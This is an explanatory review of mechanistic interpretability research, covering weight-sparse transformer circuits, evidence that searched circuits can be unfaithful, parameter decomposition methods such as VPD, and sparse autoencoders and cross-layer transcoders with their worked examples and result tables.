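The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In Python, both print("hello") and print('hello') are valid, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The model treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to that token. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other classifies it, with a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the detector's output to determine where to attend and copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the text. Suppose the head gives 90% of its attention to the opening token, where the classifier's value is +1, and the value is 0 everywhere else. The head then passes on 0.9, and the model closes the string with a double mark. If the opening token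 were a single mark, the head would pass on −0.9.

The two neurons and two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace a circuit like this without first knowing the task. That would be a big improvement on explaining one chosen behaviour at a time, but their other examples are more complicated. The main components of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

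But the bracket circuit did lead to a correct prediction. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The full model should therefore make mistakes on long nested lists, and both it and dense models of similar ability do. This is stronger evidence than the two ablation tests, because the search for the circuit did not select for the ability to predict these mistakes.

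The team spent about a day on each of the three circuits it interpreted by hand, and it chose the circuits' tasks because they looked simple.

### What small circuits cost

Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. For example, a million weights could be nonzero out of 100 million or out of a billion. Each neuron in the larger model has fewer connections, but training can place them in more positions. This is encouraging for scaling, though the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as an open problem.

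Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. In a model where 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 64 by 64 weights contains about four nonzero weights, so nearly all of the chip's work is multiplying by zero. More flexible units can skip the zeros, but on Nvidia's H100 they perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the block units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

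*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) considers it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models with sparse weights. In a summary of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, Leo Gao says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. In another post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need for special training a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

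Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the summary, asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper gives no firm answer. It says that circuits for complex behaviours will probably be very large and complicated, even on optimistic assumptions, and that AI systems may have to read them. It also says that capable models may do some things in ways that no simple description fits.

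The team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every layer. Training rewarded good predictions when the computation started in one model and finished in the other. The team then took a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single, and used a bridge to translate that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These two edits to a four-layer model show that the models share some information, but not that the dense model computes its answers in the same way as the sparse one.

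### Readable circuits that may be wrong

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the main result on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third. The circuits looked readable, but several further experiments suggested that they did not match what the full model was doing.

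One of these used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but if the search can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it can also find the wrong circuit for a behaviour the model does have.

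Nodes also played different roles in the circuits than in the full model. One node separated questions from statements in its circuit but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, whereas in the full model it attended to a person's name earlier in the text. The head still worked in the circuit because the only signals left for it to copy came from names.

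The most worrying experiment involved sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the next word should be "him". The search used only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. With two men, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Of 100 searches from different random starting points, 77 found circuits that met the target. Many of these circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, so anyone relying on one would have predicted the opposite of what the model usually does on those sentences.

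Part of the problem is that transformers rescale their activations to a standard size between layers. Switching off most of the nodes shrinks the activations, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, and a few weak contributions can look like a complete mechanism. When the replicator fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Zhang limited the rescaling in the image classifier for the same reason, and found that without the limit, the sparse models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's.

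These results are stronger evidence against the method of finding circuits than against sparse training itself. The replicator also set switched-off nodes to zero, rather than to their average values as Gao and colleagues did, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The replicator later wondered whether averages would have been more faithful, though using them would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, which requires the result to stay the same when nodes outside the circuit take any of their normal values.

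In reply, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a dense network's weights into components after training, reported a similar problem with that method. If one discarded node pushes the answer up by 3 and another pushes it down by 3, switching off both changes nothing, and the search can wrongly treat both as irrelevant. The researcher suggested switching off random subsets of the discarded nodes, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible. A circuit that still works under these tests is much less likely to depend on errors that happen to cancel.

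### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid such errors is to start from a single weight rather than a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask when a weight matters across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero, find where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python function that describes those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the function checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

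The test restores the weight only where the function applies. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring it only at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the weight's effect. A description passes if restoring the weight where the function applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring it only everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the function applies to no more than half the text.

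For each weight, the best of about 100 candidate descriptions then has to work on text that the language model has not seen. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
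| Dense story model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description. In both sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had reliable descriptions. The percentages mean less than the ranking, since using a different language model to write the descriptions changed them by up to 30 percentage points.

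So most of the weights that survive sparse training still have no description of this kind. Some may have a description that the method can't express. The functions mostly check one word or its neighbours, so they would miss a weight that matters only inside an unclosed string. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Labelling a neuron simply as responding to numbers can hide a lot of detail. The nine input weights of one such neuron had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

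### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Other researchers make the activations sparse and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which only the eight most active contribute at each token. This comes close to mechanism separability by design, since a reader can ignore the other 8,184. A language model given a description of a neuron correctly predicted 87% of the time whether the neuron would respond to a new text, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

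With 8 active neurons per layer instead of 64, the model needed only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability that the model gave to the next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains a single prompt, and the team found it by setting all the other neurons to zero, so the doubts from the replication apply here too.

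Hardware may also become less of an obstacle. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) wrote software that lets graphics chips benefit from irregular sparsity in the layers of neurons, and they report efficiency gains that grow with model size. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) finds that sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations in training when there is little data. Both papers aim at efficiency, and the kind of sparsity that saves the most computation may not make circuits easy to read.

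It may take even less compute to make a dense model sparse after training, by changing its units. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates new units between the inputs and outputs, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs. Zhang's method kept the original units and only removed connections between them, which may be why it did not produce smaller circuits.

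Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer weight tables in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining values on more text. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained to be sparse from the start, with a loss of 3.44 compared with 3.45, and the conversion used less than 1% as much text. Both models kept about a third of their weights, so the comparison does not cover models as sparse as Gao and colleagues' most readable ones. The team replaced only one table in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters.

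Ordinary neurons may be a better unit of analysis than most researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that neurons in standard language models describe the computation as sparsely as the features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that represents activations using a few features from a long list. If so, some circuits in dense models are already fairly small. But a small circuit may still overlap with many others. Yan and colleagues warn against treating even their new units as independent, because they found that some interact.

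## Can mechanisms that share neurons be separated after training?

Circuits can overlap heavily and still be separable. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a toy model that fits 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons, and *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) explains the design. Each layer contains eight blocks of neurons, and each circuit uses one block in the odd-numbered layers and one in the even-numbered layers. Signals alternate between these two blocks, while a large negative bias keeps every other block switched off. With eight choices for each block, there are 64 possible circuits, and exactly one runs on any input.

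No grouping of neurons separates these circuits, because every block is part of eight of them, and ablating one block would break all eight. The circuits are distinct in the weights, however. For example, the weights from the third block of an odd layer to the fifth block of the next layer belong to a single circuit. Two neighbouring layers of 21 neurons have 21 × 21 = 441 connections between them, so the weights have much more room for separate mechanisms than the neurons do.

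Gibson designed this network by hand, and what training produces is less clear. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed a one-layer network that uses superposition to tell, for every pair of input features, whether both are present (4,950 pairs for 100 features). Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, noted that few researchers had checked whether networks learn circuits like these, and trained small networks on the same problem. The learned circuits were dense, which makes separating them look less promising.

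### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition is meant to find overlapping mechanisms in ordinary trained networks, and it assumes that these mechanisms are separable. Bushnaq and colleagues write that without this kind of modularity, networks "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units".

The mixed network from earlier shows the idea. Two of its neurons carry (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2, where s belongs to a sum and p to a plural. Suppose one layer simply copies these two neurons to the next, so that its weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). There are at least two ways to write this matrix as the sum of two parts:

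| Split | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| By quantity | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

On a question about numbers, p is 0 and both neurons carry s/√2. In the split by quantity, the second part outputs 0.5 × s/√2 − 0.5 × s/√2 = 0, so removing it changes nothing. The split by neuron needs both parts on every question. The weights give no reason to prefer either split, so a method has to use the network's behaviour on real inputs to choose between them.

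Each part in the table is a rank-one matrix, which means that it reads a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction. Current methods break every weight matrix W into many such pieces:

W ≈ Σ U꜀V꜀ᵀ, summed over all pieces c

V꜀ is the direction that a piece reads, and U꜀ is the direction it writes to.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It is less efficient than the later ones because every component is as large as the network's entire list of weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influenced the output, then trains the k highest-scoring components to reproduce the output without the others. A penalty on the rank of the active components keeps them simple. The aim is to minimise the description length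 of the mechanisms that the network uses on each input.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this approach. A hundred components take a hundred times as much memory as the network. Researchers have to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real model uses at once. Gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing.

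Their stochastic method replaces the large components with rank-one pieces. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a piece needs 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can read features in superposition. The method also drops k and the gradients. It trains a second network, which I will call the selector in what follows, to give each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. A piece with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without any effect on the output. To check this, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

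m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece always stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high importance, so a piece should keep a high importance only if the output suffers without it.

The stochastic method recovered the expected mechanisms in several toy models, but one of those models is a weaker test than it first seemed. It appears to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's surprisingly good performance to an accidental mixing of inputs in the training labels, and the advantage disappears when the mixing is removed. The decomposition may still describe the weights correctly, but the model probably doesn't show whether the method can separate computation in superposition.

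In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the directions of one or two pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport for that athlete. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit weakened the association from athlete to sport but not from sport to athlete. Because the decomposition used only two sentences, the results don't show what the pieces do on other text.

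### Looking for the worst ablation

Random ablation can miss combinations that matter. Suppose 20 supposedly unimportant pieces each raise an answer by 1, and another 20 each lower it by 1. Removing all 40 changes nothing, and removing each piece with a 50% chance usually changes little. The chance that this random removal keeps every piece that raises the answer and removes every piece that lowers it is about one in a trillion. A gradient-based optimiser can find that combination quickly.

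Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added such an optimiser in their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The optimiser adjusts the values of r to do as much damage as possible, and the pieces have to withstand it. They found that without it, training produced decompositions for which some permitted masks gave worse results than random outputs.

The full training objective has five terms, each with its own weight β:

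L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

In the table, D measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original's, T is the number of tokens in a batch, and N is the number of weights. S꜀ is the sum of gᵖ for piece c over all tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings S꜀ closer to a count of the tokens on which the piece matters.

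| Term | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | average D under the most damaging masks | hidden dependence on "unimportant" pieces |
| Random | average D under random masks | poor performance under typical ablations |
| Importance | (1/T) Σ S꜀ | using many pieces on one token |
| Frequency | (1/T) Σ S꜀ log₂(1 + S꜀) | one piece doing several jobs |
| Remainder | (1/N) Σ (W − Σ U꜀V꜀ᵀ)² | leaving weights out of the pieces |

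The 64-circuit toy model shows why the frequency term is there. Eight circuits that share a block can merge into a single rank-one piece, which is then important whenever any of the eight is running. Suppose each circuit runs on 10 tokens. The importance term counts 80 uses whether the circuits are merged or separate, so splitting them doesn't reduce it. Splitting does reduce the frequency term, which, before dividing by T, falls from 80 × log₂ 81 ≈ 507 for the merged piece to 8 × 10 × log₂ 11 ≈ 277 for the eight separate ones.

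So whether the method separates these circuits depends on how it measures simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their measure is the best one, and they saw signs that some pieces in their language model still did two unrelated jobs.

### Results on a language model

VPD had 38,912 pieces available for the 24 weight matrices of the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model. It used about 10,000 of them, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, had any importance at a given token position. If those figures captured the whole computation, they would be strong evidence that mechanisms can be separated.

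To see how much they capture, the team compared the decomposed model's loss with the original's. They also report the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training compute that the original had used when it first reached the same loss:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
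| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The first result, 82.4%, shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The average of 205 pieces corresponds to the loss of 2.94. That is 0.23 higher than the original model's loss, which means the correct token typically gets about a fifth less probability. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training. The 205-piece account omits whatever the model gained from the other 88%, which could include the subtler abilities that people most want to explain.

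Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD does about as well while decomposing a whole model, but that model is far smaller than GPT-4.

Some of the pieces also span multiple attention heads. Several heads in the second layer attend to the previous token, and one pair of pieces, spread across those heads, seems to control this behaviour in all of them. Removing the pair's interaction destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Someone studying the heads separately would have found several partial versions of the same mechanism.

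When the team gave the method between half and four times as many pieces to work with, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count. That suggests the number reflects something about the model. But the pieces themselves were less stable. The best matches between pieces from runs with different random starting points averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, against 0.01 for untrained pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a reader could use any of them, but it would be misleading to call one set of pieces *the* mechanisms of the network.

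They also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace layers of neurons with trained substitutes made of rarely active features. With each method's usual training, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders trained on the final output too. One kind of transcoder then raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations that earlier substitutes had altered. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across all the tests. VPD seems to follow the original computation more closely, even where it predicts text less well.

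The hand edit mentioned earlier was a more practical test. One piece responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". The team changed the direction it writes to so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". They compared this edit with adapters, which are small additions to the same weight matrix, trained to make the same change. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

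People can use the pieces to change a model predictably, but so far this isn't the best way to edit one when examples are available. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces that dealt only with emoticons.

### Can "unimportant" pieces be ignored?

The table below shows what happened when an optimiser had more time to find damaging ablations. The optimiser could weaken each piece only to the extent that the selector had marked it as unimportant. The divergence is 0 if the ablated model makes the same predictions as the original, and about 0.82 if the original is certain of a word that the ablated model gives a 44% probability.

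| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps, the ablated model still wrote text that made some sense. By 320 steps, its predictions had almost nothing in common with the original model's. The model therefore depends on some combinations of pieces that the decomposition treats as unused.

Some of this dependence may be harmless. In many theoretical models of superposition, inactive circuits add a little noise to the computation, which mostly cancels out, like the unexplained deviations in Gross and colleagues' proofs. An adversary can make the noise add up by removing only the circuits whose noise shifts the output in one direction. It would be strange to conclude from the resulting error that the network was using all of those circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that a good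 decomposition need not withstand every possible ablation.

To stop the adversary from exploiting such accidents, the team makes it use the same values of r for every text in a batch. The results in the table come from this restricted version, with 128 texts per batch, so chance noise in single texts explains them less convincingly. The team thinks much greater robustness is achievable and suggests, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform when studying or editing the model.

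Weak tests can also make a circuit look much too simple. The team looked for the pieces that close the bracket in "< u , v >". When the search scaled each piece by its importance, it found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicted the closing bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial ablation. A search with adversarial tests, for a prediction of the same bracket two tokens earlier, kept 162 pieces, which is still a small share of 10,000 but far harder for a person to follow than 14.

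### Combining explanations of single inputs

An explanation of one input is of little use if it has to be thrown away for the next. VPD's strict tests are meant to ensure that such explanations combine. Suppose the network needs the set of components S₁ on input x₁ and the set S₂ on input x₂. If f(x | S) is the output on input x with only the components in S switched on, then both of these should hold:

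f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

The network should still handle each input correctly when the other input's components are also on. If it does, researchers could combine explanations of single inputs into an account of a behaviour, such as closing brackets, and then combine that with accounts of other behaviours.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate what the condition rules out with a decomposition that is just a lookup table. Each training input has its own component, which produces the right output by itself and is marked as important only on that input. One more component, always marked as unimportant, makes the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output using one component at a time, but it can be constructed without looking inside the network.

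A network with a single weight of 6 shows how the lookup table fails. On the inputs 1 and 2, the network outputs 6 and 12. The lookup table has a component of 6 for each input and a third component of −6, which brings the total back to 6. Each input's own component gives the right output, but when both are active, the weight is 12 and the outputs are 12 and 24. The faithful decomposition has one component of 6 that serves both inputs, so the weight is still 6 when the components for both inputs are active.

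This partly answers Wentworth's objection that a system made of readable pieces isn't necessarily readable. If the condition holds, the pieces at least don't disrupt one another when combined, but a person could still fail to understand what thousands of them do together.

Researchers could also fail to understand how two separate pieces of the weights act together. Both pieces can feed the same neuron, and the neuron's response to both may differ from the sum of its responses to each. For example, suppose a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, and one piece contributes 2 while the other contributes −1. The neuron's activation is 1, but its responses to the pieces alone are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. An explanation of this neuron therefore has to include how the pieces interact.

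In a rough first measurement, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most such interactions were weak, except those within groups of related pieces and those involving a few pieces that are almost always active. This is encouraging, but the measure doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output. Their attribution graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another but not what function connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone.

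### Decomposing only what someone wants to know

VPD takes a lot of compute on large models, so *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms behind chosen inputs into small components. It leaves the rest of each weight matrix in one large catch-all component. On the chosen inputs, an adversary turns the catch-all components down by varying amounts, so the small components have to produce the right output without relying on them. On all other text, the catch-all components stay on.

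A search of the same four-layer model for the mechanisms that handle CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, found 1,638 pieces, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made of only these pieces behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language. On English text, it tended to repeat the word "the".

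They also ran a small check on whether explanations combine. They decomposed the model separately for "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd" respectively, and then for both lines together. Of the 77 pieces in the joint result, 69 closely matched a piece from at least one of the separate results, and 32 of those seemed to serve both lines. Two such similar prompts are an easy case, but this is what we would expect if the method were finding real parts of the network.

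The best evidence comes from a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of components that seemed specific to the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and swapped the directions they write to. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised the components for swapping, and an edit like this would be very unlikely to work if the two associations were entangled with everything else. However, the researchers tried only these two pairs.

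The rest of the model may still be inseparable, because the catch-all components can contain any kind of computation, including entangled computation, that the method never has to explain. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that memorised completions are unusually easy to isolate. They add that if a model performs a task in several redundant ways, the method may find only some of them.

### Reaching larger models with weaker tests

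*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reaches larger models with a different method, activation-supported parameter decomposition. The method learns a set of features and a set of rank-one pieces together, and pairs each piece with one feature, so that the piece is on only when its feature is active. The pieces also have to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, a much more direct training signal than the output of the whole model many layers later.

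They decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces. In two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, they decomposed one matrix each. To test the pieces, they showed a language model four examples that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
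|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

Edits were also more precise. In Qwen, removing the pieces most relevant to a chosen feature changed that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, no better than random.

These results show that people can find readable pieces of weights in a fairly large model, but the results are weaker evidence about whether those pieces can be separated. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's ablation tests because these had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. Their pieces therefore don't have to withstand arbitrary combinations of ablations, and nothing in the training ensures that explanations of different inputs combine. A piece can have a clear theme and be easy to edit while the computation still depends on many pieces that are supposedly off.

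VPD's failure on the larger models is hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the long path from a weight matrix to the model's output, but adding their local training signal to VPD raised its scores only to 25% and 24%. VPD's developers also warn that it usually needs careful tuning for each new model. These matrices may be harder to separate, but the experiment can't distinguish that from a badly trained decomposition.

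### Could such a method discover entanglement?

A method that rewards separable pieces will always return some pieces, but it isn't circular, because a poor division should be detectable from the results. When the computation is entangled, the selector may mark most pieces as important on every input, which makes the explanation no shorter than the network. If it marks only a few, ablating the rest changes the output. In the modular-addition network, for example, the selector should mark all five frequencies as important on every sum.

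The tests have to be strict partly because the selector is so powerful. Judging by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model they decomposed. It also receives the whole text, including words that come after the one the model is predicting. It could therefore help produce the right output just by choosing which pieces to switch on. The team acknowledges that a decomposition could reach almost perfect scores this way if training rewarded it for matching the output with exactly the selected pieces. Random and adversarial ablation make this harder because the selector no longer controls exactly which pieces are on.

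The selector's size also matters for description length. A full explanation of the model would have to include when each piece is used, and the most accurate description of that is currently the selector, a network larger than the model. Short labels such as "opening brackets" are much easier to read but only approximate.

The language model results fall between the two outcomes. Few pieces are important at once, which suggests separability, but those pieces recover only 11.8% of the pretraining compute, and a strong adversary can ruin the predictions using the others. The missing part could be separable mechanisms that the method failed to find, many individually small effects, or entangled computation. A better decomposition would rule out entangled computation if it closed the gap with equally few pieces. If it didn't, the cause could still be the optimiser, the selector or the measure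 of simplicity.

The model's second layer already poses this problem. It has only 848 pieces in use, while each of the other layers has between 1,943 and 3,709, and its pieces interact unusually often. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that their decomposition of the layer is "somewhat pathological". They may well be right, but a layer whose mechanisms are entangled could look much the same.

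## How far can feature-based explanations go without separate mechanisms?

Methods that split up the weights have so far decomposed whole models only up to about the size of GPT-2 Small. Researchers have analysed much larger models by identifying which features a model represents on each input. This approach assumes that only a few features are active at once, but not that each behaviour has its own mechanism.

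### Listing the features

The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of features from a much longer list:

a = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Da

E and D are tables of learned weights, and b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, a holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training penalises both the gap between x and x̂ and the activity of features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each x with only a few features. Like superposition, the method works best when features are rarely active at the same time, because features that are active together distort one another's measured strengths.

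A list of features doesn't explain how the network computed them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) object in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders decompose activations rather than mechanisms. In principle, a network could use all its neurons to compute every feature, and an autoencoder would still find only a few active features on each input.

### Replacing the neurons

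A transcoder captures a layer's computation more directly than a sparse autoencoder does. It receives the same input as a layer of neurons and learns to predict that layer's output, using a wider layer in which few units are active at once. According to *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, this avoids the unmanageably large circuits that result from tracing connections between autoencoder features, which typically combine many neurons that each apply a nonlinear function to their input. In a transcoder, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation on the current input multiplied by a weight that is the same for every input. Transcoders trained on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

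Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the model's running totals at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer of neurons and all later ones:

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k up to l

Here aₖ holds the strengths of the features at layer k, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of the neurons in layer l.

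Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains that a reader has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in the first layer. But the shorter account may be less faithful to the original model. In the longer one, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer version doesn't show it.

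The team trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. When the team replaced all the neurons in the 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

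### Tracing one prompt

A match of 50% is too low for the substitute to stand in for the original everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt and draw an attribution graph of the result:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real output of a layer, they add the difference back as an "error node". Nobody can interpret these nodes, and the graph doesn't show what caused them.
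3. They freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token attends to each earlier one, at the values from this run. They also freeze the factors that rescale the activations.
4. They calculate how much each active feature or error node contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. They remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

After the second and third steps, the corrected substitute gives exactly the original output on this prompt. Freezing also makes the contributions add up. The total input to a feature t is

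hₜ = Σ aₛwₛ→ₜ, summed over all earlier nodes s

where aₛ is the activation of the earlier node and wₛ→ₜ is the weight between the two. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.4, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.2, and an error node that contributes −0.1. Its total input is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.3, so a reader can see that Texas mattered most.

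Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The final pruning step typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes".

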